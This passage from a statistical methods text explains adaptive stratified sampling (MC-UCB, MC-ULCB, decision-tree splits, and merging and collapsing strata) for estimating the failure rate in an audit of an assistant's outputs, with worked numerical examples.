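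The constant β controls how cautious the method is. For verdicts scored 0 or 1, Carpentier and colleagues suggest $\beta=\sqrt{5\ln n}$, where *n* is the total budget. With 1,000 labels this is about 5.9, so a stratum with 50 labels gets an allowance of about 1.66. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail verdict cannot exceed 0.5, and the allowance stays above that until a stratum has about 550 labels. In an audit of this size, MC-UCB therefore allocates labels mainly by stratum size. If the allowance were the only term, the allocation would be proportional to $W_h^{2/3}$, which gives 567, 246, 134 and 53 labels and a standard error of 0.45 points.

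Carpentier and colleagues prove that MC-UCB comes close to Neyman allocation as the budget grows. For given strata, its variance exceeds the minimum by an amount that falls roughly as $n^{-3/2}$. The minimum itself falls as $1/n$, so the excess eventually becomes negligible by comparison. The excess can be larger when one stratum's share under Neyman allocation is very small, and a separate bound of about $n^{-7/6}$ covers that case. These results guarantee little for small audits. With 1,000 labels in the running example, one explicit version of the bound allows an excess greater than the variance of a single verdict.

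Carpentier and Munos tested MC-UCB in simulations that priced an option using five equal strata and 100,000 random draws, and averaged the results over 50,000 runs. At three settings, MC-UCB's excess over the ideal allocation was seven to eight times smaller than that of Jourdain and Etoré's algorithm run in three steps. It was also 6% to 12% smaller than that of GAFS-WL, a method from Varun Grover's 2009 master's thesis that sets a minimum number of draws for each stratum and then follows the estimated standard deviations. Carpentier and Munos caution that this small lead may come from tuning. With so large a budget, even GAFS-WL took at least 316 draws from each stratum before relying on its estimates, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the methods would compare for an auditor who has a few dozen labels per stratum.

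Another disadvantage of a simple pilot is that the auditor must choose its size before she knows how hard the problem is. According to Carpentier and colleagues, a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ observations gives nearly the best guarantee for the hardest cases, while one of about $n/\ln n$ does better on easier cases with large budgets. For a budget of $n = 1{,}000$ labels, these are 100 and 145 labels, ignoring constants. MC-UCB adjusts the amount of exploration as it goes, though it still needs the total budget in advance to set β. Baharav, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Function Evaluation via Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that methods like this also have no rule for when to stop. Their example is a software tester who wants to run tests until she is 98% sure of the failure rate to within one percentage point.

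### When the pilot finds no failures

Suppose the auditor labels 50 outputs in each group as a pilot. She can expect about 25 failures in D, 10 in C and 2 in B. In A, the chance of finding no failures is $0.995^{50}$, or about 78%. If she finds none, the estimated standard deviation in A is zero, and the Neyman formula gives A no further labels, although it is the largest group and should have 378.

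If she finds the expected number of failures in each of the other groups, she ends up with 50 labels in A, 459 in B, 374 in C and 117 in D. If she had fixed this allocation in advance, the standard error would have been 0.75 points, worse than the 0.60 of a simple random sample. She would not see this in her results, because she found no failures in A, so it adds nothing to her estimate or her calculated standard error. She would report a rate of about 3.4% with a standard error of 0.26, and her 95% interval would contain the true 3.75% only about three quarters of the time.

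A larger pilot would be impractical. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in A, she would need 598 pilot labels there, far more than Neyman allocation gives A in the whole audit. Jourdain and Etoré's algorithm reserves one label per stratum at each step, so it would eventually find a failure, but at a failure rate of 0.5% this would take 200 more steps on average.

Overestimating a stratum's standard deviation does much less damage than underestimating it. In about 20% of pilots, the auditor finds exactly one failure in A. She then estimates its failure rate as 2% and its standard deviation as 0.14, twice the true value. She gives A 547 labels instead of 378, but the standard error is only 0.44 points. It therefore makes sense to err on the high side when choosing a standard deviation for planning.

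### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum number of labels for each stratum. Carpentier and Munos used a minimum of $\sqrt n$ for GAFS-WL, which is 32 for a budget of 1,000, fewer than the pilot already has. They report that for some problems the method's excess variance never becomes small compared with the optimum. A minimum of 200 would protect A much better, but with 40 strata it would require 8,000 labels, far more than the budget allows.

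MC-UCB avoids the problem because its allowance stays positive when the estimate is zero. After the clean pilot, $B_h$ is about three times as large for A as for B, so the next label goes to A. But MC-UCB also gives many labels to strata that really are uniform. Carpentier and Munos note that a stratum with no variance gets about $n^{2/3}$ draws from MC-UCB and only about $\sqrt n$ from GAFS-WL, so GAFS-WL is likely to do better when such a stratum exists.

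The auditor can also add prior counts, which are imaginary results, before estimating the standard deviation. Neufeld and colleagues describe a bandit method, Thompson sampling, that adds prior counts to its successes and failures. If the auditor adds one pass and one failure to each stratum, a clean pilot of 50 in A becomes 1 failure in 52, and the estimated standard deviation is 0.14 instead of zero. After *n* clean labels the estimate is close to $1/\sqrt n$. Prior counts therefore work much like MC-UCB's allowance, though that allowance is about 12 times as large for a stratum with no failures. The auditor should use the imaginary results only for planning. If she left them in the final calculation, A's estimated failure rate would be too high on average, which would raise her overall estimate by about 0.13 points even with 518 real labels in A.

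She can also shrink the estimated allocation towards the proportional one. If $\hat q_h$ is the estimated Neyman share, she uses

$$n_h=n\big[\lambda W_h+(1-\lambda)\hat q_h\big],$$

with λ between 0 and 1. Every stratum then gets at least a fraction λ of its proportional share, so the variance of the planned allocation is at most $1/\lambda$ times that of proportional allocation, however bad the pilot was. With λ = ½, the standard error can be at most 1.41 times as large. Baharav and colleagues use a similar safeguard, but they add an equal share for every group instead of a proportional one. An equal share gives less protection when the neglected stratum is the largest.

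The next table applies each remedy to the same pilot, which found no failures in A and the expected number in each of the other strata. For simplicity, it uses the pilot's estimates throughout, although MC-UCB would normally update them after every label. The standard errors assume that the auditor fixed each allocation in advance. The last column shows the standard errors if the whole of A contained no failures.

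| Rule | A | B | C | D | Standard error, A fails at 0.5% | Standard error, A never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Neyman, no remedy | 50 | 459 | 374 | 117 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Minimum of 200 labels | 200 | 330 | 270 | 200 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| MC-UCB, β = 5.9 | 520 | 265 | 156 | 59 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| One prior pass and failure | 518 | 252 | 176 | 54 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Half proportional | 350 | 341 | 237 | 72 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
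| Half equal | 125 | 366 | 322 | 187 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The plain rule is best if A never fails, but a pilot of 50 with no failures cannot establish that. In this example, every remedy loses some precision if A never fails, at most 0.11 points, but gains at least 0.23 points if A fails at 0.5%. The half-proportional rule does especially well partly by luck, because half of A's proportional share is close to its Neyman allocation. More generally, the rule lets the auditor know the worst case before she starts, and she doesn't have to derive a constant from theory.

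She can improve on all of these rules by allocating the remaining 800 labels in batches. Adding 300 labels in A to the 50 from the clean pilot gives her a 78% chance of finding at least one failure there. If she finds one, her estimate of A's standard deviation will be above zero, and she can use it to allocate the next batch.

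## Splitting a stratum after seeing results

Under Neyman allocation, the variance of the estimate is $(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h)^2/n$. An auditor who already allocates her labels well and cannot get more can still reduce the variance by changing the strata. If some kinds of output in C fail much more often than others, sampling them separately lowers the variance.

### The gain from a split

Suppose the auditor splits stratum *h* into parts 1 and 2. The gain is the fall in weight times standard deviation:

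$$\text{gain}=W_h\sigma_h-(W_1\sigma_1+W_2\sigma_2).$$

The gain is never negative when it is calculated from the true standard deviations. The variance in the stratum, like that in the whole population, is the variance within its parts plus the variance between them, so $\sigma_h$ is at least the average of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, weighted by the sizes of the parts. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain is zero only when both parts have the same failure rate.

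In the running example, suppose one kind of request accounts for most of the failures in C. The outputs for that kind of request form C2, and the rest of C forms C1.

| Stratum | Weight | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.08 | 20% | 0.400 | 0.0320 |
| C1 | 0.06 | 5% | 0.218 | 0.0131 |
| C2 | 0.02 | 65% | 0.477 | 0.0095 |

The gain is 0.0094, which lowers the sum over all strata from 0.1306 to 0.1212. The standard error falls from 0.41 to 0.38 percentage points and the variance by about 14%. C needed 245 labels, but C1 and C2 together need only 187, so the other 58 go to A, B and D.

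The benefit of a split depends on the size of the stratum, the allocation, and the difference in failure rates. The next table compares four possible splits.

| Split | Gain | Fall in variance, Neyman | Fall in variance, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| C into C1 and C2 | 0.0094 | 14% | 19% |
| C into halves that fail at 15% and 25% | 0.0004 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| D into halves that fail at 20% and 80% | 0.0020 | 3% | 6% |
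| A into a tenth that fails at 5% and a rest that never fails | 0.0341 | 45% | 0.5% |

A difference between 15% and 25% is hard to detect with 50 labels in each half, but missing it barely increases the variance. The split of A is nearly useless under proportional allocation, because the clean part keeps its 630 labels. Under Neyman allocation it is the best of the four splits, because those labels can be used elsewhere. In practice the auditor cannot be sure that the clean part is clean. If she uses the half-proportional rule, the clean part still gets 315 labels, and the split lowers the variance by 28%. The split of A is also the hardest to find, since 378 labels in A contain only about two failures.

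### Greedy splitting

*Adaptive stratified sampling for non-smooth problems* describes an algorithm that makes one split at a time, always choosing the one that looks best at that moment. The paper is about computer simulations, where each draw is an expensive run of a model with randomly chosen inputs, and the strata are regions of the space of possible inputs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a first batch at random, starting from a single stratum or a few coarse ones.
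2. In every stratum with enough draws, try each permitted cut. All cuts go through the middle, so a rectangular stratum with three inputs has three candidates, one for each input.
3. For each candidate, sort the existing draws into the two halves, estimate both standard deviations, and calculate how far the variance of the overall estimate would fall.
4. Make the single cut with the largest estimated fall. Each half gets half of the old stratum's weight and keeps the draws that lie in it.
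5. Divide a new batch among the current strata by a mixture of proportional and Neyman allocation, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With pure Neyman allocation, step 4 selects the cut with the largest gain as defined above. With proportional allocation, it selects the cut that most reduces weight times variance.

One group of test problems resembles an audit in which features fully determine the verdict. The model returns 1 inside a quarter circle and 0 outside it, with the radius set so that each result is equally likely. Only strata that the curve crosses have any variance, so the algorithm keeps cutting those and sends most draws there. In one run it began with 30 draws and ended with 10,000 draws in 17 strata. The paper measures success by how many times more draws simple random sampling would need for the same precision. At the largest sample sizes, the results were:

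| Problem | Random inputs | Times more draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 2 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Same problem with a sphere | 3 | 10 to 40 |
| Same problem in four dimensions | 4 | typically 5 to 10 |
| Stress on a geological fault near an injection well | 2 | more than 1,000 |

The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because the boundary passes through a larger share of the strata. A square divided into 10,000 equal strata has 100 along each side, and a curve passes through roughly one stratum in 100. In four dimensions, the same number of strata gives only 10 along each side, and the boundary passes through roughly one in 10. The algorithm also did better than simple random sampling on problems about gas flow and underground carbon dioxide storage, but on the storage problem it needed large samples to gain more than a factor of ten.

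The algorithm can fail to split a stratum that needs splitting if all the draws there give the same result. The paper derives an upper limit on the probability of this, which depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. When the kurtosis is unknown, the paper suggests assuming a value such as 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. That assumption is unsafe when failures are rare. With 50 labels, a kurtosis of 3 gives a limit of about 4%, but the verdicts in stratum A have a kurtosis of 198, which gives a limit of 80%. The true probability is 78%.

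### Splitting with a decision tree

A decision tree sorts items by a series of questions, such as whether a text is longer than 500 words, and each final group, or leaf, can serve as a stratum. In *Adaptive stratified Monte Carlo using decision trees*, Chopin, Wang and Gerber (2025) use one sample to grow the tree and another to compute the estimate.

The method begins with *N* random draws, where *N* is a power of two. It builds a tree by dividing the whole space in half along the input that gives the smallest average variance in the two halves. It then divides each half in the same way until there are *N* boxes of equal size. If a box contains too few draws to compare the inputs, the method splits it along a random input. It then takes one new draw from each box and averages the *N* results. This requires 2*N* runs of the model, but the estimate is unbiased because it does not use the draws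 that determined the boxes.

People who use trees for prediction usually prune them to remove branches that fit chance patterns in the data. Chopin and colleagues do not need to, because extra splits cannot increase the variance of their estimate and the fresh draws are independent of the tree. Their model also contains no noise, so the same inputs always give the same result.

For a linear function in which $s_0$ inputs matter, they prove that the best cut removes at least a fraction $3/(4s_0)$ of the variance in a box. With one relevant input, halving its range leaves a quarter of the variance. The bound does not depend on the number of irrelevant inputs, but it assumes that the cuts are chosen using the true variances.

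Chopin and colleagues tested the method on an exponential function of 5, 15 and 50 inputs, each less important than the one before, and on a calculation for choosing between statistical models of German credit data with 5 to 20 inputs. In every test, the method's typical error over 256 runs was lower than that of simple random sampling. They show the size of the improvement only in graphs. These plot the error against *N*, so part of the advantage may disappear once the preliminary draws are counted.

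Because the tree considers one cut at a time, it can miss a feature that helps only after two cuts. Suppose the failures in C are all among the shortest quarter and the longest quarter of its outputs, which fail at 40%. Halving C at the median length gives two parts that both fail at 20%, so the tree sees no gain, although separating the middle half from the rest would lower the overall variance by 18%. (Chopin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sine wave, for which halving does in fact help, but their argument holds for a cosine wave.)

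Takei, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments*, avoid this by choosing all the strata together. The candidate strata include any interval between preset cut points, such as the middle half of a range, and combinations of conditions on several features. A solver picks the set of candidates that gives the smallest variance. On one real and one simulated dataset, their method matched or outperformed clustering and ordinary decision trees. However, the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of features.

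### From simulations to a list of outputs

An auditor can use the same criterion and search, but she cannot generate new outputs on demand. A new stratum of 40 outputs can supply at most 40 labels. Halving a feature's range also does not necessarily halve the population, so she has to count how many of the million outputs fall on each side. In *Simulation Model Calibration with Dynamic Stratification and Adaptive Sampling*, Jain, Shashaani and Byon (2024) do this with large sets of wind-farm data. They search for a cut using only the sampled records, because that is faster, and then calculate the exact weights of the two parts from the full dataset.

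Each new stratum should also lie inside a single old one, as it does in the greedy algorithm. Suppose the auditor has used Neyman allocation and then forms a stratum from 10,000 typical outputs in C and 10,000 in A. She has labelled about 31 of the outputs from C but only 5 from A. About 10% of the outputs in the new stratum fail, but the plain average of its labels would be about 17% because most of the labels come from C.

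Simulations and audits differ most in how much stratifying can reduce variance. In a simulation, the inputs determine the result, so small enough strata have almost no variance. In an audit, two answers of the same length on the same topic can get different verdicts, and splitting on length and topic will never separate them. The 100-fold or 1,000-fold gains in the simulation tests are therefore a poor guide to the gains to expect in an audit.

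Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, study a problem closer to an audit, with a large pool of unlabelled items whose features are known. Their method uses some labels to train a classifier that divides the pool, and then allocates the rest with a rule similar to MC-UCB. They prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, the squared error is at most about

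$$\frac{\nu+e^{-cn/\log n}}{n},$$

where *c* is a constant and ν is the error of the best classifier that the features allow. The exponential term soon becomes negligible, so the possible saving depends on ν. In the running example, the best rule based on groups A to D can do no better than pass everything, which is wrong for 3.75% of outputs. The variance of a single verdict is 3.61%, so the bound promises no improvement over a simple random sample, even though Neyman allocation halves the variance.

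The same example shows a problem with using a classifier to find boundaries. When every kind of output is more likely to pass than fail, the most accurate classifier passes everything and draws no boundary. Morimoto and colleagues suggest weighting the two kinds of error differently. If a missed failure counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the classifier flags any group that fails more than one time in 11, which would separate C and D from A and B.

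### Choosing features to split on

An auditor can split a stratum on anything she knows about every output before reading it, such as its language, length, date, request topic, assistant version, automatically assigned cluster, or score from an automatic judge. She cannot split directly on something only a reviewer notices, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer. She could split on whether an answer mentions a dose, because a program can search all one million outputs for that.

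With many strata, the choice of feature matters more than the exact cut points. *On adaptive stratification* (Etore, Fort and colleagues, 2008) develops a method for pricing financial options that minimizes the same sum of weights times standard deviations. Its strata are slices through the space of inputs. The paper proves that as the number of slices grows, the variance depends on the direction of the cuts but not on their positions, provided the slices leave at least one direction undivided. In one test with 100 slices, the variance fell from 0.186 to 0.0016 as the method improved the direction.

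The position of the boundary matters even when a stratum is split into only two parts. If the auditor draws C2 too widely and includes another 2% of the population from C1, the wider stratum has a failure rate of 35%, and the split lowers the variance by 6% instead of 14%.

### A split that fits noise

Suppose an auditor labels 100 outputs drawn at random from the whole million, and 3 fail. Her estimate is 3%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. She looks for what the 3 failures have in common and finds a combination of length, date and other features that includes all of them and none of the 97 passes. Only 5,000 of the million outputs, or 0.5%, fit this description, and she makes them a stratum. Every label inside the stratum is a failure and every label outside it is a pass, so the stratified estimate is

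$$0.005\times 1+0.995\times 0=0.5\%.$$

Neither part shows any variation, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The auditor would report 5,000 failures with apparent certainty, when the true number is 37,500.

The formula treats the 3 labels inside the boundary as a random sample of those 5,000 outputs, but she drew the boundary there because of those labels. If she had fixed the boundary in advance, it would have contained 0.5 labels on average, and 3 or more only about 1.4% of the time.

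Such boundaries are easy to find when there are many features. The range between the lowest and highest of three random outputs on a numerical feature covers, on average, half of the population. With eight unrelated features, the smallest box around the three outputs covers on average $(1/2)^8$, or 0.4%, of the population. The auditor could therefore find a tight boundary around her failures even if none of the features were related to failure. The split criterion would also rank this boundary above every other cut, because it reduces the estimated standard deviation to zero.

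Less extreme versions are common. Suppose the auditor has 80 labels in C and tries 20 unrelated ways of cutting it in half, none of which affects the failure rate. There is a 64% chance that at least one cut shows a difference of about 18 percentage points or more between the halves' failure rates. Jain and colleagues warn that trees and other greedy methods perform poorly when they rely on small or noisy samples.

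### Safeguards

Before reading any outputs, the auditor should list the features she may split on, all of them known for the whole population. This keeps her from inventing a category to fit the failures she has just seen. A short list also reduces the chance that some feature lines up with the failures by coincidence, and allowing cuts only at the median makes it harder to draw a tight boundary around a few labels.

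The auditor should also require a minimum number of labels in each part. Jain and colleagues required at least five in their tests, which would already rule out a stratum with only three labels. With a minimum of 30, any stratum containing the 3 failures would also contain at least 27 passes, so it would cover nearly a third of the population and the estimate would stay close to 3%. Takei and colleagues instead exclude strata with too few members of the population, because variance estimates for very small strata are unstable. Neither minimum guarantees a good estimate of the standard deviation. A sample of 30 from C1 contains no failures about 21% of the time, so she still needs the protections against clean pilots after she splits.

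A penalty on extra strata stops her from making splits that bring little benefit. Under post-stratification, the variance includes a cost for the random number of labels in each stratum. Jain and colleagues give the formula

$$\frac1n\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_h(1-W_h)\sigma_h^2 ,$$

leaving out smaller terms. A good split reduces the first sum, while a useless one leaves it unchanged and increases the second. Cutting C into halves with the same failure rate raises the variance by about 0.5% with 1,000 labels and about 5% with 100. Jain and colleagues also stop splitting when no remaining cut scores better than the last one they accepted, on a measure based on the share of variance removed. Takei and colleagues simply set a maximum number of strata. MC-ULCB, an extension of MC-UCB, also weighs finer strata against the labels needed to learn about them.

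Jain and colleagues recommend post-stratification when the strata keep changing, because the sample is drawn without using the stratum boundaries. Post-stratification avoids mixing outputs sampled at different rates, but it does not prevent fitting noise, since the auditor with three failures was also using it. It also gives up Neyman allocation, so the standard error would be 0.49 points even after splitting C, compared with 0.41 for Neyman allocation without the split.

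The strongest protection is to fix the new boundaries and then label a fresh sample on both sides. If the auditor labels 30 more outputs inside her 0.5% stratum and the boundary is unrelated to failure, she should find about one failure instead of 30. An estimate that uses only fresh labels, as in the method of Chopin and colleagues, is unbiased however badly she chose the boundaries. The greedy algorithm keeps all its draws, so its final estimate may be biased, although the paper reports that in its tests the bias was about as large as the chance error in the average from simple random sampling.

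In a small audit, using new labels to find a split can reduce the precision of the estimate. If the auditor uses 500 of her 1,000 labels to find the split of C and the other 500 for the estimate, her standard error is 0.54 points, compared with 0.41 if she leaves C whole and uses all 1,000. Splitting C improves precision only if she uses fewer than about 140 labels to find the split, unless she can reuse those labels in the estimate without introducing bias. She can also find boundaries using labels from an earlier audit, which leaves all the new labels for the estimate. If the assistant has changed since then, the old boundaries may no longer improve precision, but they cannot bias an estimate that uses only new random samples.

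## Merging strata and choosing how many to keep

If the auditor knew every stratum's standard deviation, splitting a stratum could never make the estimate under Neyman allocation less precise. In practice she estimates the standard deviations from labels, and each split leaves fewer labels per stratum. Beyond some point, another split wastes more labels through bad estimates than it can save.

Suppose she divides B into ten topics of 20,000 outputs each, and all ten fail at 4%. Neyman allocation gives B about 300 labels, so each topic should get 30. She starts with 20 per topic. Each topic has a 44% chance of showing no failures, so about four of the ten look uniform. If she gives those four no more labels and shares the remaining 100 among the other six, B contributes 9% more variance than it would with 30 labels per topic. If she had left B whole, the first 200 labels would have contained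 about eight failures, and the chance of finding none would have been 0.03%.

### Cheap and expensive merges

A merge reverses a split, so it raises the variance of the estimate by exactly as much as the split would lower it. After the split of C, the running example has five strata, A, B, C1, C2 and D. C2 holds 2% of the outputs and has a failure rate of 65%, while D holds 2% and has a failure rate of 50%. Merging them would give a stratum with 4% of the outputs and a failure rate of 57.5%. Its weight times its standard deviation would be 0.0198, compared with a total of 0.0195 for the two separate strata. The sum over all strata would rise from 0.1212 to 0.1214, which would increase the variance by about 0.4%.

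The next table compares this merge with four others, each starting from the same five strata. The last column shows how many labels the auditor would have to add to her 1,000 to make up for the merge.

| Merge | Failure rates | Rise in variance | Extra labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C1 | 4% and 5% | 0.1% | 1 |
| C2 and D | 65% and 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| C1 and C2 | 5% and 65% | 16% | 161 |
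| A and B | 0.5% and 4% | 22% | 217 |
| A and D | 0.5% and 50% | 73% | 732 |

The gap between two strata's failure rates is a poor guide to how much precision is lost by merging them. C2 and D are 15 percentage points apart, but their standard deviations are almost equal, so Neyman allocation would sample them at nearly the same rate even if they stayed separate. Merging A and B would lose more precision, although they are only 3.5 points apart, because B's standard deviation is nearly three times A's and the two strata hold 90% of the outputs.

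Making both of the merges that add little error reduces the five strata to three, and the standard error stays at 0.38 points. These three strata do better than the original four groups, which had worse-placed boundaries and a standard error of 0.41 points.

The merges also make the pilot more reliable. With 50 pilot labels in each stratum, the chance of finding no failures is 13% in B and 8% in C1. If the auditor merges the two strata and spreads the same 100 labels across them, the chance falls to about 1%.

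To find merges systematically, the auditor can divide the range of a numerical feature, such as length, into many narrow bins and then join neighbouring ones. Takei and colleagues prepare candidate strata this way. They join adjacent bins to maximize a score that favours different averages between bins and little variation within each bin, while keeping every bin above a minimum size.

Each extra stratum can also add a fixed amount of work. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation*, study quick estimates from large databases, where the system must locate each stratum's records before it can sample them. Their method adds a fixed amount of work per stratum to the work of sampling, and looks for the plan that reaches a given precision with the least total work. An auditor may have similar extra work if she has to brief a reviewer on each new kind of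 output. If a briefing takes as long as labeling 20 outputs, it is worth separating C1 from C2 but not C2 from D.

### MC-ULCB

*Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration* (Carpentier and Munos, 2013) describes MC-ULCB (Monte Carlo Upper-Lower Confidence Bound), which chooses the strata and the allocation of draws together. It extends MC-UCB, which allocates draws among fixed strata using upper bounds on their standard deviations.

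The method needs a tree of nested strata, fixed before sampling begins. The whole population is at the top. A cut divides it into two halves of equal weight, further cuts divide each half in two, and so on. The results determine how far down the tree the method goes in each part of the population:

1. Draw an opening sample from the whole population. Within any stratum, always sample next from the half with fewer draws, choosing at random if they are level. If the stratum later splits, each half already has its share of the draws.
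2. Split a stratum once it has enough draws and its estimated weight times standard deviation is large enough. Smaller strata need fewer draws, but not in proportion: a stratum with an eighth of the weight needs a quarter as many.
3. Give each new half a score that determines how many draws it gets. The score is based on an upper confidence bound for the half that looks less variable and on a lower bound for the other. If the halves are too close to tell apart, they get the same score. Draws therefore shift towards the more variable half, but cautiously, in case the difference is due to chance.
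4. Stop exploring when every stratum has enough draws for its score. Among all the sets of strata that the explored tree allows, choose the one with the smallest estimated variation plus a penalty for extra strata.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on the chosen strata, using a rule like MC-UCB's.
6. Calculate the estimate by weighting each of the finest explored strata separately, including any that step 4 merged.

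With high probability, exploration takes at most a quarter of the budget. The quantity that step 4 minimizes is

$$\sum_h W_h\hat\sigma_h+\lambda\sum_h W_h^{2/3},$$

where λ is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$ apart from logarithms. The first sum is the one that determines the variance under Neyman allocation, and it falls as the strata get finer. The second sum rises. Cutting a stratum into equal halves increases its penalty by 26%.

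Suppose λ is 0.05 and the auditor knows the standard deviations. Splitting C into C1 and C2 reduces the first sum by 0.0094 and raises the penalty by 0.0021, so the rule accepts the split. Splitting C into halves that fail at 15% and 25% reduces the sum by only 0.0004 and raises the penalty by 0.0024, so the rule rejects it. Joining C2 with D would also be better under the rule, because keeping them apart reduces the sum by 0.0002 but raises the penalty by 0.0015. However, MC-ULCB can merge strata only by undoing splits in its tree, so it could not join C2 and D, which come from different branches.

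Carpentier and Munos judge the method by the variance that its final sample counts would give if someone had fixed those counts in advance. They prove that, with high probability, this is at most

$$\min_{\text{strata}}\left[\frac{\big(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\big)^2}{n}+C\,\frac{\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\,\sum_h W_h^{2/3}}{n^{4/3}}\right],$$

plus a smaller term. The minimum is over every set of strata in the tree. For each set, the first term is the variance under Neyman allocation and the second is the cost of learning the standard deviations. MC-ULCB therefore does nearly as well as MC-UCB would on the best strata in the tree, without knowing in advance which those are. The price is a larger constant *C*, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the budget.

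The proof assumes that the budget is known, that every cut produces halves of equal weight, and that the method can sample any part of the population at will. It also assumes limits on the size of the values and their noise, which pass-or-fail verdicts satisfy. The guarantee does not by itself provide a margin of error. The interval that Carpentier and Munos suggest is valid if the noise is symmetric, but pass-or-fail verdicts are symmetric only at a failure rate of 50%.

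The constants from the theory also make the penalty far too large for a small audit. With 1,000 labels, λ would be in the thousands and the rule would never split anything. An auditor could still keep the form of the penalty and choose λ by simulating audits on data from earlier audits.

For their experiment, Carpentier and Munos set the constants after studying the range of the results. They estimated the price of an Asian option, a contract whose payoff depends on an asset's average price over time. Each draw was a random price path, and the strata grouped the paths by the final value of the underlying random process. In a typical run with 2,000 draws, MC-ULCB kept about 15 strata, which were narrower where the payoff varied more. The next table shows the mean squared error over 10,000 runs, as a percentage of the error from simple random sampling.

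| Method | 200 draws | 2,000 draws | 20,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-UCB, 5 equal strata | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| MC-UCB, 10 equal strata | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| MC-UCB, 20 equal strata | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| MC-UCB, 40 equal strata | 92 | 91 | 85 |
| Adaptive method of Etore, Fort and colleagues | 85 | 83 | 81 |
| MC-ULCB | 80 | 77 | 75 |

MC-ULCB had the lowest error at every budget, 10% to 12% below the best MC-UCB result. The MC-UCB runs used only equal strata, so part of this lead comes from placing the boundaries better. Carpentier and Munos say that the method of Etore, Fort and colleagues makes weaker assumptions about the data, so it cannot tune its exploration as closely.

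### How the number of strata should grow

In the table, the best number of equal strata rises from 10 to 20 to 40 as the budget grows. *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (Carpentier and Munos, 2012) derives a rule for this increase. A minimax choice has the best worst-case performance.

They consider *K* strata of equal size, formed by cutting along *d* numerical features. Coarse strata miss some of the possible gain because failure rates still vary inside them. The variance lost this way is at most about $K^{-\alpha/d}/n$, where α describes how smoothly the results change with the features. If the failure rate and standard deviation never change faster than some fixed slope, α is 1. The cost of learning the standard deviations is about $K^{1/3}/n^{4/3}$ under MC-UCB, apart from logarithms. The first quantity falls with *K* and the second rises,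 and they are equal when

$$K\approx n^{\,d/(d+3\alpha)}.$$

With α = 1 and ignoring constants, this gives the following numbers of strata.

| Labels | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 100 | 316 |

Under the rule, the number of strata should grow more slowly than the budget. With one feature, ten times as many labels justify fewer than twice as many strata. The rule does not give an exact target, because the optimum depends on constants and on α, which the auditor does not know.

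Carpentier and Munos also prove that no method can guarantee that the extra variance from having to learn how much each stratum varies will be below the order of $K^{1/3}/n^{4/3}$. Their proof uses pass-or-fail results, so it applies directly to audits. In the proof, half the strata have a 50% failure rate. Each of the others has a failure rate of either 0.5 or 1.5 times some low rate, and the method has to find out which.

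A rough calculation shows why this is hard. If the low rate has standard deviation σ, telling the two possibilities apart takes about $1/\sigma^2$ labels in a stratum, but Neyman allocation gives such a stratum only about $n\sigma/K$. These are equal when $\sigma^3$ is about $K/n$. If σ is smaller, the stratum gets too few labels for us to tell how many it needs. With ten strata and 1,000 labels, this threshold is a σ of about 0.22, or a failure rate of about 5%. Strata like B and C1 are therefore among the hardest to allocate labels to. Strata with much lower rates are even harder to learn about, but they contribute less to the variance.

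The best number of strata changes when the results contain no noise. *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Monte-Carlo integration of Differentiable functions* (Carpentier and Munos, 2012) studies smooth functions that always return the same value for the same input. For a design fixed in advance, the minimax choice is to use as many strata as samples and draw once at random from each. The mean squared error then falls as $n^{-(1+2/d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of inputs. With one input, doubling the number of samples divides this error by eight, while under simple random sampling it would halve the error.

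Audits do contain noise, because outputs with the same known features can get different verdicts, so the benefit of more strata eventually runs out.

### Strata with one label

Some official surveys divide the population so finely that they sample only one or two units per stratum. The estimate is still unbiased, but one unit provides no information about variation within its stratum. Survey statisticians therefore pair similar strata and compare their results, a method they call collapsing strata. They use the collapsed strata only to calculate the standard error, and the estimate keeps the original strata and weights.

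Suppose the auditor has one label from each of two strata. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be their contributions to the estimate, each equal to the stratum weight if the output fails and zero if it passes. The collapsed estimate of the variance of their sum is $(t_1-t_2)^2$. Its average value is

$$\mathrm{Var}(t_1)+\mathrm{Var}(t_2)+(T_1-T_2)^2,$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the average values of $t_1$ and $t_2$. The last term should not be there. It is the squared difference between the strata, which the formula mistakes for variation within them. Collapsing therefore normally overstates the variance, and the error is smallest when the paired strata are most alike.

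In the running example, suppose the auditor forms 1,000 strata of 1,000 outputs each, with each stratum inside a single group, and labels one output per stratum. If each stratum fails at its group's rate, the true standard error is 0.54 points, as under proportional allocation. Pairing strata within the same group gives the right variance estimate on average. Pairing them at random gives a variance estimate corresponding to a standard error of 0.60 points, the same as for a simple random sample, so the auditor's stated margin of error would reflect none of the precision she gained by stratifying.

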